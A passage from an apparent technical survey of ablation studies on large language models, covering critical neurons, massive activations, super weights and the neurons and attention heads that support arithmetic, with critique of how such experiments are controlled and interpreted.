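The researchers then tested three models of 70 to 72 billion parameters on seven benchmarks. Setting the critical neurons to zero reduced every score to exactly zero. The intact models had scored 44.2%, 31.4% and 14.2% on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The damaged models also scored zero on factual questions, computer code and following instructions, so the drop on MATH does not show that these neurons are specific to mathematics. The damaged Llama-3.3-70B printed a row of slashes both when asked for 2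 + 2 and when asked who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*.

The scoring rules help explain why the scores were exactly zero. MMLU-Pro, the test of general knowledge, offers up to ten options per question, so guessing would usually score about 10%. But Qin and colleagues accepted only replies in the form "The answer is (X)", so a row of slashes scored nothing. On MGSM, a set of word problems, they counted signs of reasoning, such as arithmetic symbols and the word "therefore", and did not check the answers. The zeros are good evidence that the models could not write usable replies, but they don't show whether the models retained any internal ability to calculate.

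Most of these critical neurons are also not MLP neurons in the sense used here, because they are in the output projection. The study counts many more units as neurons. Its figures imply that Llama-3-8B has about 226 million, roughly 500 times its number of MLP neurons. The researchers also zeroed units in the two matrices that compute the MLP activations. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing the ten highest-ranked of these units raised perplexity from 17.9 to 73.6, while zeroing four critical neurons raised it above a million.

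### Damage that appears only when several units are missing

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B has three critical neurons. Qin and colleagues zeroed them one after another and asked the model for the capital of France. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one neuron zeroed and 0.46 with two, and it was still the top answer. With all three zeroed, its probability fell to 0.000005, and more than 30,000 other tokens ranked higher.

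For two smaller models, the researchers tested every combination of the four critical neurons. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B:

| Critical neurons at zero | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

Ablating each of the four neurons separately produces increases in average loss that add up to about 0.09 nats. Ablating all four together raises it by 11.4 nats, about 125 times as much. A researcher who tested only single neurons would probably have dismissed all four.

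Arithmetic could have the same kind of backup. If two units can each do the same job in a sum, ablating only one will do little harm, and both will look unimportant. Llama-3-8B has about 105 billion pairs of MLP neurons, far too many to test, but a shortlist of 20 candidates has only 190 pairs. Even a clear joint effect would only support a claim about the pair, not about a single math neuron.

### Massive activations

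Some of the most damaging ablations involve hidden dimensions with unusually large values. An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose values, or the weights that produce them, are unusually large across many layers, while a massive activation is a single extreme value in one coordinate at one token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* defines a massive activation as a value above 100 that is also at least about 1,000 times the median size of the values in the same layer.

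In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur in only two dimensions, 1,415 and 2,533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a short prompt are therefore massive. The largest averages about 2,557, compared with a typical size of 0.2, and varies little from text to text. The same study also identified ten other dimensions in this model with moderately large values at many tokens.

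Zeroing the four values in the layer where they first appear made perplexity infinite and lowered average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, slightly worse than guessing. Replacing them with their means left accuracy at 68.94%. Zeroing four median-sized values as a control did no harm, but it changed the model's activations far less, so the mean replacement is the more informative comparison.

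Zeroing large activations does not always damage a model. When Owen and colleagues zeroed massive activations, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.99 to 26 million in Mistral-7B but stayed at 10.99 in OPT-6.7B. The effect also differed within the Gemma-3 family, where perplexity rose from 6.88 to 172 in the 4B model but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in the 12B model. The researchers found no clear way to predict which massive activations a model depends on, so the only way to find out is to ablate them.

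Massive activations can also appear on number tokens, such as "2" in a date or year in LLaMA2-70B. A search that compares text full of numbers with ordinary prose could therefore select a dimension with massive activations even if that dimension has nothing to do with calculation.

### Where the extreme values come from

Researchers have proposed several causes of outlier dimensions. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) confirmed that two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, are highly sensitive to the removal of these dimensions, and linked the outliers to how often tokens appear in the training data. The Adam training algorithm, which Caples and Neuhaus tested, may explain why extreme values line up with single coordinates.

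Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the values arise in trained Llama and Qwen models. One or two early layers usually produce them, mainly in the MLP. In LLaMA2-7B, the function $\sigma$ in each MLP activation, $\sigma(g_n \cdot x)\,(u_n \cdot x)$, has almost no effect on the tokens concerned, and for the important neurons the vectors $g_n$ and $u_n$ are nearly parallel. The MLP's output in an affected coordinate $k$ is then roughly

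$$m_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2,$$

where $s$ is a particular direction and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant. Doubling a token's component along $s$ makes the output four times as large. The affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they become extreme together and in fixed proportions. Most tokens have almost no component along $s$ and therefore stay in the normal range.

The first token is an exception because it can attend only to itself. Early attention layers therefore apply the same linear function to it in every prompt, which turns its vector towards $s$. In Llama-3-8B, 99.77% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Later layers rarely add anything to the residual stream large enough to change these values, until one or a few layers near the end of the model cancel them by writing values of the opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them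 All* (2026) also reports that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer, and links them to that layer's normalisation and weights.

Between those layers, normalisation makes the affected tokens' vectors nearly identical, whatever the tokens were. Many attention heads put a large share of their attention on these tokens, which researchers call attention sinks. Zeroing a massive activation can therefore disturb many heads at once. Removing such a large value also causes normalisation to rescale the other coordinates. This would explain why the damage affects both sums and ordinary sentences.

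Models can learn to work without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained several 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. Adding a second normalisation step after each attention and MLP block lowered the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, and perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. So an ablation that ruins a trained model shows that this model relies on the value, not that language or arithmetic requires it.

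### Large values that hardly matter

Earlier research measured how similar two words are inside a model, often with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that one to five "rogue dimensions" dominated this measure in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In one late layer of XLNet, a single dimension accounted for 99.6% of the average similarity between random tokens.

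The researchers then ablated each dimension in the last four layers and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominated similarity scores changed the predictions very little. The mismatch between a dimension's effect on similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT.

This finding is compatible with the collapse of LLaMA2-7B because the two experiments removed values at different depths. The LLaMA experiment removed them in an early layer, before most attention layers had used them. Timkey and van Schijndel worked near the end of the model, where little computation remains. They also zeroed the dimension's normalisation parameters instead of its value in the residual stream. In a model like GPT-2, this avoids rescaling the other coordinates.

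*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that outlier dimensions in the last layer favor frequent words, but that other dimensions can outweigh them when the context calls for a rarer word. Most of these outlier dimensions in Pythia-12B were not outliers in earlier layers. Ablating one could change the probability of a numeral by making common words more or less likely, without affecting the calculation.

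### One weight among billions

The smallest known critical units are single weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found one in Llama-7B whose removal ruins the model's text. For comparison, they kept this "super weight" and removed 7,000 of the model's other largest weights:

| Test of Llama-7B | Intact | Without the super weight | Without 7,000 other large weights |
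|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 5.67 | 1,211 | 6.08 |
| LAMBADA (predict a passage's last word) | 73.5% | 0.5% | 69.9% |
| PIQA (choose between two options) | 78.7% | 59.9% | 78.5% |

Guessing scores 50% on PIQA, which makes the damage look much smaller there than on LAMBADA. When scores are corrected for guessing, the model lost about 65% of its ability on PIQA and 99% on LAMBADA. A researcher who compared written sums with PIQA could easily mistake this general damage for a selective loss of arithmetic.

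The super weight is in the third layer's MLP output projection, where it connects neuron 7,003 to hidden dimension 3,968. Zeroing that neuron would therefore remove the super weight's contribution. In LLaMA2-7B, the super weight writes to dimension 2,533, one of that model's two dimensions with massive activations.

These weights help create massive activations. Removing the one in Llama-7B made the massive activation 75% smaller. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the activation, the model recovered only about 42% of its lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways. Removing it made common words and punctuation more likely. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

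To find a super weight, the researchers ran a single prompt and recorded the largest values entering and leaving each layer's output projection. If neuron $n$'s activation $h_n$ and the weight $v_{n,k}$ are both unusually large, their product dominates the output in coordinate $k$:

$$m_k \approx h_n v_{n,k}.$$

The researchers located the weight from the neuron where the input spikes and the hidden dimension where the output spikes. They then removed the weight and repeated the search until the largest activations had shrunk. Most models they examined had at most three super weights, but Phi-3-mini had six.

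In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (July 2026), Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag removed the weights at published super-weight positions in five models, and all five collapsed. Llama-3-8B fell from 80.8% to 25.1% on ARC-Easy, a four-choice science test on which guessing scores about 25%. In five other models, zeroing the two largest weights found in the output projections had no measurable effect. The largest weights in one of these, Qwen2.5-1.5B, were bigger than those in OLMo-1B, one of the models that collapsed.

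This shows that size alone does not identify a super weight. The five unaffected models may still have super weights, because Subramanian and colleagues did not search them for activation spikes. Two of these models were Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B. Qin and colleagues found four critical neurons in the instruction-tuned version of each, and Owen and colleagues made both models collapse by zeroing their massive activations.

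In OLMo-7B, multiple-choice scores again understated the damage. Removing two super weights raised the model's perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but its ARC-Easy score fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

### How to recognise a general collapse

A few checks can usually distinguish a broken model from one that has lost some ability to calculate:

1. **Read the outputs.** Compare replies from the intact and ablated models to the same sums and to some simple questions without numbers. Slashes or repeated fragments in reply to both kinds of question indicate a general collapse. It is important to read the intact model's replies too. When Qin and colleagues asked the undamaged Llama-3.3-70B for 2 + 2, it remarked that most people could solve the problem easily and gave no number.
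2. **Count malformed answers separately from wrong ones.** Suppose that ablating a unit reduces the number of correct sums from 180 out of 200 to 12. If only 20 replies contain a number, the model has mostly lost the ability to answer. If 195 contain one, a problem with numbers or calculation is more likely.
3. **Measure perplexity and unrelated tasks.** At least one of these tasks should require written answers, such as naming a capital city. A large rise in perplexity on text without numbers is strong evidence of general damage.
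4. **Look for massive activations.** Print the largest values in the residual stream, especially at the first token, before and after the ablation. If an extreme value disappears, repeat the test with the unit at its mean for that token position, to check whether the model has merely lost a constant that it needs for all tasks.
5. **Ablate the unit partially.** This helps when full ablation destroys every ability, because the order in which the abilities fail may still differ.

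For partial ablation, let $h$ be the unit's normal value and $c$ its replacement. The new value is

$$h_\beta = c + \beta(h-c),$$

where $\beta = 1$ leaves the model intact and $\beta = 0$ is full ablation. The researcher lowers $\beta$ in small steps, runs the same arithmetic and language tests at each, and notes when each score begins to fall. These invented results show why this can help:

| $\beta$ | Unit A: sums | Unit A: written language questions | Unit B: sums | Unit B: written language questions |
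|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 89% | 79% | 60% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 45% | 42% | 25% | 77% |
| 0.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Units A and B look identical under full ablation but differ under partial ablation. As the ablation of A gets stronger, arithmetic and language begin to fail at about the same strength, as expected in a general collapse. With B, arithmetic fails while language is still nearly intact, so B is worth testing further, with control units and with language questions that are as easily disrupted as the sums.

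The scaling steps need to be small, because a collapse can be sudden. Qin and colleagues scaled down the seven critical neurons of Llama-3.3-70B. The model's perplexity was 5.54 normally, 6.09 with the neurons at half strength, 2,194 at 30%, and 3.85 million at zero. Testing only at half and zero strength would not have shown where the collapse began. Reversing the neurons' signs without changing their size raised perplexity only to 25.8, far less than setting them to zero did. For these neurons, the size of the value seems to matter more than its sign.

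## What ablation has found about arithmetic, from single neurons to small sets

Zeroing 320 MLP neurons can destroy a language model's ability to add, and zeroing one attention head can more than halve its accuracy on addition. Neither the studies behind these results nor similar studies of other models report a single MLP neuron or hidden dimension whose removal destroys arithmetic but spares language. The closest case is an attention head in Llama-3.1-8B, and a head is a much larger unit.

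### Neurons that promote one number

In *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) examined one-digit sums such as "3+5=" in Llama-7B, an older model with 11,008 MLP neurons per layer. They scored each neuron by how much adding its output to the residual stream raises the log-probability of the model's answer. They then removed an important attention head and noted which neurons' scores fell most.

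For "3+5=", the top neuron was number 3,696 in layer 28. Its contribution to the log-probability of "8" fell from 0.82 to 0.13 when the head was missing. Its output vector promotes "8", "eight", "VIII" and the French, German and Italian words for eight, so the neuron seems to help the model produce the number eight, whether or not the number comes from a sum. A test on sentences such as "An octopus has eight arms" would show whether it does anything specific to arithmetic.

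Yu and Ananiadou repeated the selection for every one-digit addition and subtraction. They measured how much accuracy the model lost without the most important neurons, and how much it lost without all the other neurons in layers 17 to 31:

| Important neurons selected per sum | Loss when these are ablated | Loss when all the others are ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68.4% | 38.2% |
| 20 | 86.8% | 18.4% |
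| 30 | 89.5% | 13.2% |
| 50 | 96.0% | 7.8% |
| 99 | 100% | 3.9% |

Each sum depends heavily on a few dozen of the roughly 165,000 neurons in these layers. But the researchers selected a new set for each sum, based on its answer, so the ten neurons for "3+5=" differ from the ten for "9-2=". Ablating the neurons that most promote "8" might also stop the model from copying an 8 from a sentence.

Yu and Ananiadou also ablated one neuron at a time to test whether important neurons in earlier layers help activate those in later ones. Ablating the earliest of the 99 neurons lowered the activations of the important neurons by 15.8% on average. This is a real effect for a single neuron, but it does not show that any answers changed.

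Other single units have larger effects, but these are not specific to arithmetic. The neuron that Huang and Liu found in Qwen3-4B influences which number the model picks from a range, a task that involves no calculation. Zeroing a massive activation in one hidden dimension can ruin a model's general language along with its arithmetic.

### Thousands of neurons with simple rules

The work of Nikankin and colleagues helps to explain why a single neuron usually matters so little. They tested the late MLP neurons of Llama-3-8B one at a time. During a sum such as "226 - 68 =", they replaced the neuron's activation with its value on another sum, such as "21 + 17 =". If $r$ is the right answer and $r'$ is the answer to the other sum, the neuron's effect is

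$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1,$$

where $P$ is a probability before the replacement and $P^*$ is the probability after it. Both fractions measure relative change, so a neuron can score highly without threatening the right answer. Suppose that $P(r)$ falls from 0.98 to 0.97 and $P(r')$ rises from 0.0001 to 0.0003. The effect is then about 1, almost entirely because a very unlikely answer became three times as likely. When the researchers used logits instead of probabilities, however, the most important components stayed the same.

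Only a few neurons in each layer had a large effect. For each operation, the researchers kept the top 200 neurons in each of 16 layers (3,200 in total, or about 1.4% of the neurons in those layers) and replaced the rest with their average activations. The right answer's logit stayed close to normal. The averages came from arithmetic prompts, so the replaced neurons could still signal that the prompt was a sum. The 3,200 neurons are therefore enough to distinguish one sum from another within the late MLP layers, with the attention heads and earlier MLPs left intact.

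Many of these neurons follow a recognisable rule. Some rules cover a range of results. For example, neuron 12,439 in layer 24 supports subtraction results between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond to remainders (such as when the first number is even), to digit patterns (such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place), or to two equal numbers. In division, some promote a small set of unrelated results. Nikankin and colleagues call the whole collection a "bag of heuristics".

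A program assigned the rules to neurons. For a rule that covers $k$ sums, the program takes the $k$ sums on which a neuron is most active, or those whose answers the neuron contributes to most. The neuron matches the rule if the rule covers at least 60% of these sums. Of the important neurons, 91% matched at least one rule. But a broad rule such as "the first number is even" covers half of all sums, so a neuron unrelated to the rule would score about 50% on average. There are also 83 remainder rules for each number, so some matches may be accidental. Ablation is a better test of whether the rules matter.

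In one ablation experiment, the researchers zeroed every neuron that matched a given rule. They tested the model on 100 sums covered by the rule and 100 others, all of which the intact model had answered correctly earlier. Accuracy on the covered sums fell by 29 points on average, from 95%, and accuracy on the others usually fell less. The loss was partial because several rules apply to each sum, so the remaining neurons could still support the right answer. Some neurons also don't respond to all the sums their rule covers.

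In a second experiment, the researchers started from individual sums instead of rules. For each sum, they ablated neurons whose rules applied to it and compared the damage with that from ablating equally many neurons whose rules did not. Ablating the matching neurons did far more damage. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 of them per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero, even in versions of the model saved early in training. This is a strong control because the neurons in both sets matter for arithmetic and differ mainly in their rules. But both experiments only compare sums with other sums, so they don't test whether the neurons also contribute to ordinary text.

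In the first MLP layer, about 1% of the neurons are enough to support arithmetic. These neurons respond to individual number tokens. One is active for numbers above 100, and another for numbers ending in 8. They act before the model has combined the two numbers in the problem, so they would presumably also respond to "178" as a page number.

Nikankin and colleagues say that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it, but their own figures suggest more sharing. On average, the neurons common to two operations made up 54% of all those important for either. For two sets of 3,200, the number in common, $n$, satisfies

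$$\frac{n}{6{,}400 - n} = 0.54, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \approx 2{,}244.$$

About 70% of the neurons important for one operation are therefore also important for another. The 45% is probably the proportion of the combined set that is important for only one of the two operations. But a neuron chosen for its effect on subtraction may have little effect on division, so a test of arithmetic should report each operation separately.

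### Neurons for particular digits

Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, found a much smaller set of neurons that Llama-3-8B needs for addition. They ranked the neurons in the model's last 16 layers by the same patching effect and took the top 320, or 0.14% of the neurons in those layers. Zeroing these neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 random neurons left it at 92.1%, averaged over three draws.

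Three draws is a small sample, but such a large difference is very unlikely to be luck. It is harder to interpret, because the random neurons were probably much less active on sums, so zeroing them changed the computation less. Du and colleagues also define arithmetic neurons by how much removing them damages arithmetic, without requiring that general language ability stay intact. The critical neurons whose removal makes a model print rows of slashes would also fit this definition.

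Their next experiments provide better evidence that the neurons are tied to particular results. They trained a linear classifier to read a digit of the answer from the 320 activations, and it was right more than 90% of the time for each of the units, tens and hundreds digits. They then used the classifier's weights to rank the neurons for each digit, such as a 6 in the units place. As they zeroed more of the highest-ranked neurons for that 6, accuracy fell sharply on sums with answers ending in 6 and only mildly on other sums.

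The researchers then tried to change the answer from one specific number to another. To change the answer to 120 + 16 from 136 to 137, they zeroed the top 50 neurons for a final 6 and set the top 50 for a final 7 to their average values on sums ending in 7. Across all pairs of digits, this produced the intended units digit in 81.4% of cases and the intended tens digit in 68.1%. General damage could make a model fail at addition, but it would not reliably produce a chosen digit, so this result is stronger evidence about what the neurons do than the fall to 0.3%.

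The method succeeded in 95.2% of cases when changing a final 0 to a 2, but in only 29.9% when changing it to a 4. Du and colleagues suspect that this reflects how the model represents numbers, since changes between distant digits tended to be harder. They also tried a version of Nikankin and colleagues' matching method that used only rules about the answer's digits, and could assign just 66 of the 320 neurons to a rule. Neurons can therefore help control a digit even if their strongest activations don't follow a simple digit rule.

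Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, also found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds, but much larger ones. They selected the neurons whose activations best distinguished the calculations in each column, such as 7 + 1 in the units column of 347 + 231. In Llama-3-8B, about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer they studied belonged to one of the three groups.

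To test the groups, the researchers replaced the activations of one group with those from another sum. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. If the units group controls only the last digit, copying its activations from the second sum into the first should give 573. In Llama-3-8B, this copying produced exactly the intended answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. None of the sums involved carrying, which keeps the columns independent and makes the test easier to interpret.

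These exchanges are activation patching, not ablation, so they show what the groups control but not what the model loses without them. A group can also have a narrow function without being small. Baeumel and colleagues found similar groups in Gemma 2 9B, which splits numbers into single digits, so the groups are not just a result of Llama treating "347" as a single token.

### The same neurons in sums, code and word problems

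A set of neurons that serves arithmetic in general should affect the answer however the problem is written. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, from July 2026, tested this in three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers wrote the same calculations as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. For each form and each operation, they used gradients to select 2,000 candidate neurons per layer, then patched each candidate individually and re-ranked them by measured effect.

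The three rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and less in longer lists. So the most important neurons are the most likely to matter for all three forms, while many less important ones matter mainly for one.

The researchers chose neurons using 100 prompts for each form and operation, and tested them on another 100. In the keep-only test, they replaced the activations of all the other late MLP neurons with their averages. About 100 to 500 neurons per layer restored nearly all of the correct answer's normal logit for addition and subtraction, but multiplication and division needed more. In the knockout test, ablating only the shared neurons quickly reduced the logit, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

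Testing on separate prompts makes these results more reliable, but the random neurons matched the shared ones only in number. The keep-only test also left every attention head and all the MLPs before layer 16 intact, so it shows that the shared neurons are sufficient within the late MLPs, not that they can do arithmetic on their own.

In a third experiment, the researchers looked for calculations that the model got right in one form and wrong in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. The researchers concluded that most such failures happen because a shared circuit has the wrong activations rather than because the model uses a different circuit.

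The first half of this conclusion is well supported, but the experiment doesn't show where the failures begin. The late neurons help write the answer, so copying their activations from a correct run may supply the answer even if the original error was a misread word or a number that never reached the last token.

The study also cites Nikankin and colleagues and Du and colleagues as evidence that ablating arithmetic neurons leaves many other abilities comparatively intact. The ablations described above don't establish this, because they measured only arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues' finding that arithmetic and language circuits overlap little makes the claim plausible, but those circuits consisted of connections between whole heads and MLP blocks rather than individual neurons. Testing the claim would require ablating the same neurons and measuring language directly.

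### Removing weights that matter for math but not for reading

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, did measure other abilities, but they ablated weights instead of neurons. Their method, MathNeuro, uses a score from an earlier pruning method called Wanda. The score for a weight $W_{ij}$ is its size multiplied by the size of the input it acts on, added up over $N$ examples:

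$$S_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} |W_{ij}|\;\lVert X_j^{(k)} \rVert_2 .$$

Here $X_j^{(k)}$ contains the values of input $j$ at all the tokens of example $k$. A weight of 0.1 with an input of size 20 scores 2 on that example, while a weight of 0.5 with an input of size 2 scores 1. Wanda removes the lowest-scoring weights because the model usually works well without them, whereas MathNeuro starts from the highest-scoring weights.

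The method has three steps:

1. Score every attention and MLP weight on word problems from GSM8K, and list the top $K$% in each layer.
2. Do the same with questions from a language benchmark, either RACE (reading comprehension) or MMLU (general knowledge).
3. Take the weights on the first list that are not on the second, and set them to zero.

Without the subtraction in step 3, removing all the top weights for GSM8K made the models lose their other abilities too. With it, GSM8K performance still collapsed, but scores on RACE and MMLU fell only about as much as they did after removing the same number of random weights. This pattern held in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-1B, MathNeuro removed 1.51% of all weights with MMLU as the comparison and 1.84% with RACE, roughly 20 million weights in either case, spread fairly evenly through the layers.

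With at least 100 examples, two random samples of questions gave lists of weights that were about 95% the same. Multiplying the selected weights by a small factor, usually 1.1 for GSM8K, instead of removing them raised GSM8K scores by 3 to 6 percentage points without noticeable harm to RACE or MMLU. This improvement is useful evidence because general damage to the model could not explain it.

Several features of the experiment may make the loss look more specific to mathematics than it is. Like a ranking by activation, the score ignores whether the product of a weight and its input affects the answer. The subtraction also depends only on whether a weight makes the top $K$%. If $K$ is 15, a weight that ranks just inside the top 15% on GSM8K and just outside it on RACE counts as specific to math, although it ranks almost the same on both. The researchers also tried eight values of $K$ and reported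 the one that worked best.

The tests also differed in format. For GSM8K, the model had to write out a solution after seeing eight worked examples, while RACE and MMLU are multiple-choice. He and colleagues' pruning results showed that removing parts of a model can destroy its written answers but leave its multiple-choice scores almost unchanged. The format matters because a pruned model can get stuck repeating itself, as Llama-3.2-1B did on a problem about how much more money Betty needs to buy a $100 wallet. Betty already has half of the money, and her parents and grandparents give her more. The intact model solved the problem. After pruning based on RACE, the model repeated many times that Betty's parents or grandparents had given her $15, and never reached an answer.

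We can't tell from such a reply whether the model has lost the ability to calculate, because it got stuck before doing any calculation. The version pruned using MMLU did make a numerical mistake, giving $15 as twice $15, but it also repeated itself. Bare sums, which need only one number as an answer, would separate a loss of arithmetic from a tendency to get stuck repeating text.

Some evidence suggests that pruning did not cause a general failure to write. Both pruned models still wrote fluent explanations when answering a medical question from MMLU, although one chose the wrong diagnosis. Christ and colleagues also tested the models on tasks they had not used to select the weights. Performance fell on three more mathematics tests, including the multiple-choice MathQA, but mostly held up on five other tasks. One of the five was predicting ordinary Wikipedia text, which tests general language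 better than more multiple-choice questions would.

A stronger comparison would reverse MathNeuro's selection and remove weights that are important for RACE but not for GSM8K. If reading performance then fell sharply while arithmetic stayed largely intact, the two experiments together would form a double dissociation. Random weights are a weaker control because most have much lower importance scores than the weights MathNeuro removes.

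### One head for addition and another for division

At the level of attention heads, a single ablation can do serious damage. Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the parameters of each of Llama-7B's 1,024 heads in turn and tested the model on 1,600 two-digit problems, some in digits and some in number words. Removing any one of 976 heads cost at most about 2 points of overall accuracy. Only three heads cost 10 points or more. These are the results for the two whose effects differed most:

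| Two-digit task | Intact | Without head 22 of layer 17 | Without head 19 of layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 96.8% | 42.9% | 92.5% |
| Subtraction | 94.4% | 72.3% | 93.2% |
| Multiplication | 56.6% | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| Division | 51.4% | 48.2% | 13.8% |

The first head matters much more for addition, and the second for division. This double dissociation makes general damage an unlikely explanation, and the differences are too large for chance to be plausible, even after a search through 1,024 heads. But both tasks are arithmetic, so the comparison doesn't show whether either head also matters for language.

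Yu and Ananiadou suggest that the heads store memorised one-digit facts, such as 5 + 2 = 7. Their main evidence is that removing the addition head harmed the prediction of digits that depend on a carry about as much as that of digits that don't. The damage was also similar for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. But removing a head that copies one of the numbers to the last token would produce the same results, because the model needs that number in every case. Such heads exist in Llama-3-8B, so this explanation is at least as plausible.

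### Finding important heads with 100 tests

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for important heads without ablating each one separately. In each run, they zeroed a random selection of heads and measured the model's score on 100 GSM8K problems. They then worked out which heads best explained the variation between runs. Let $y_i$ be the score in run $i$, and let $\Phi_{ij}$ be 1 if head $j$ was off in that run and 0 otherwise. The method assumes that

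$$y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \Phi_{ij}\,x_j + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\beta_0$ is the score with every head on, $x_j$ is the effect of removing head $j$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else, including interactions between heads.

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so 100 runs are far too few for ordinary regression. The researchers used Lasso, which chooses the effects that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \Phi_{ij}\,x_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |x_j|,$$

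where $M$ is the number of runs. The last term penalises every non-zero effect, so the solution attributes the differences to a small number of heads. This works if only a few heads matter and their effects roughly add up. For GSM8K, each run turned off about 20 heads, arranged so that every head was off about equally often, or roughly twice in 100 runs.

In one comparison, ablating the five heads found in this way lowered GSM8K accuracy by 48.4 points. Ablating the five heads that ranked highest when all 1,024 were tested individually lowered it by 47.9 points. A slower search, which chose one head at a time and retested all the others after each choice, found a set whose ablation lowered accuracy by 55.4 points, but it needed 5,120 evaluations.

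The researchers then tested the method on six models, repeating the search with different random seeds. They used the average of four benchmarks, HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, as their measure of general ability:

| Model | GSM8K, intact | GSM8K without five heads | Loss in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5% | 37.8% | 1.0 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7% | 24.8% | 1.3 points |
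| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9% | 10.1% | 1.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.8% | 22.5% | 0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.6% | 22.1% | 1.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% | 31.9% | 0.7 points |

GSM8K scores drop a lot in every model. Ablating five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score by only about 6 points on average, although the drop varied a lot between draws. Random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones would make a better control.

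The replacement value made little difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the five heads lowered GSM8K by 40.6 points, and setting them to their means lowered it by 36.3. General ability fell by 1.0 points either way. The damage therefore did not come mainly from zero being an unnatural value for the heads.

Bair and colleagues also used a benchmark called Arithmetic, which tests calculation more directly than word problems do. Removing the GSM8K heads lowered the Arithmetic score from 85.3% to 25.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 68.3% to 14.7% in Llama-3.2-3B. In Llama-3.2-1B, it fell only from 51.7% to 49.7%, although the GSM8K score fell by more than two thirds. The heads found in this smallest model must therefore matter for some other part of solving a word problem, which testing on GSM8K alone would not have shown.

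The largest loss, 60.5 points in Qwen2.5-7B, is also hard to interpret. Four of the five heads listed for that model are in its first two layers, and one of them is among the top five heads for finding rhymes. Since GSM8K and the rhyming test both require written answers, this head may support writing in general. None of the four benchmarks of general ability requires the model to write, so they would not detect this.

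### Two heads that fetch the numbers

In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the damage came from two heads that Nikankin and colleagues had already identified in Llama-3-8B. Head 21 of layer 16 attends to the first number in a sum, and head 13 of layer 15 attends to the second. Ablating these two alone lowered the GSM8K score by 35 points. Bair and colleagues' method found both heads without being given their locations, which is good evidence that they are important.

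The method was less reliable at finding the other heads. With 100 runs, it found on average half of the top two heads and a third of the top five that individual ablation had identified. Using 300 runs raised these shares to 67% and 53%. Bair and colleagues explain that the lower-ranked heads contribute little, so different searches pick different ones.

Ablating one head in Llama-3.1-8B, probably the one that attends to the second number, lowered the model's GSM8K score from 78.5% to 50.4% and left its average on the general benchmarks unchanged. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to finding a single unit that a model needs for arithmetic but not for language. Ablating the other four heads as well lowered the GSM8K score by another 20.3 points.

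Ablating these heads may damage arithmetic because they carry numbers to the last token. If a head no longer brings 68 there, the later MLPs cannot subtract it from 226, even if they are working normally. The model may therefore still be able to calculate. Stolfo and colleagues' question about how many pens Paul has would help to test this. If the ablated model could not copy the 5 from "Paul has 5 pens and 12 apples", the head would be retrieving numbers more generally, not only for arithmetic.

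Bair and colleagues also tried the opposite, keeping the important heads and removing most of the others. The model performed poorly, so the important heads are not sufficient for the task, although they are necessary.

### Heads that only look mathematical

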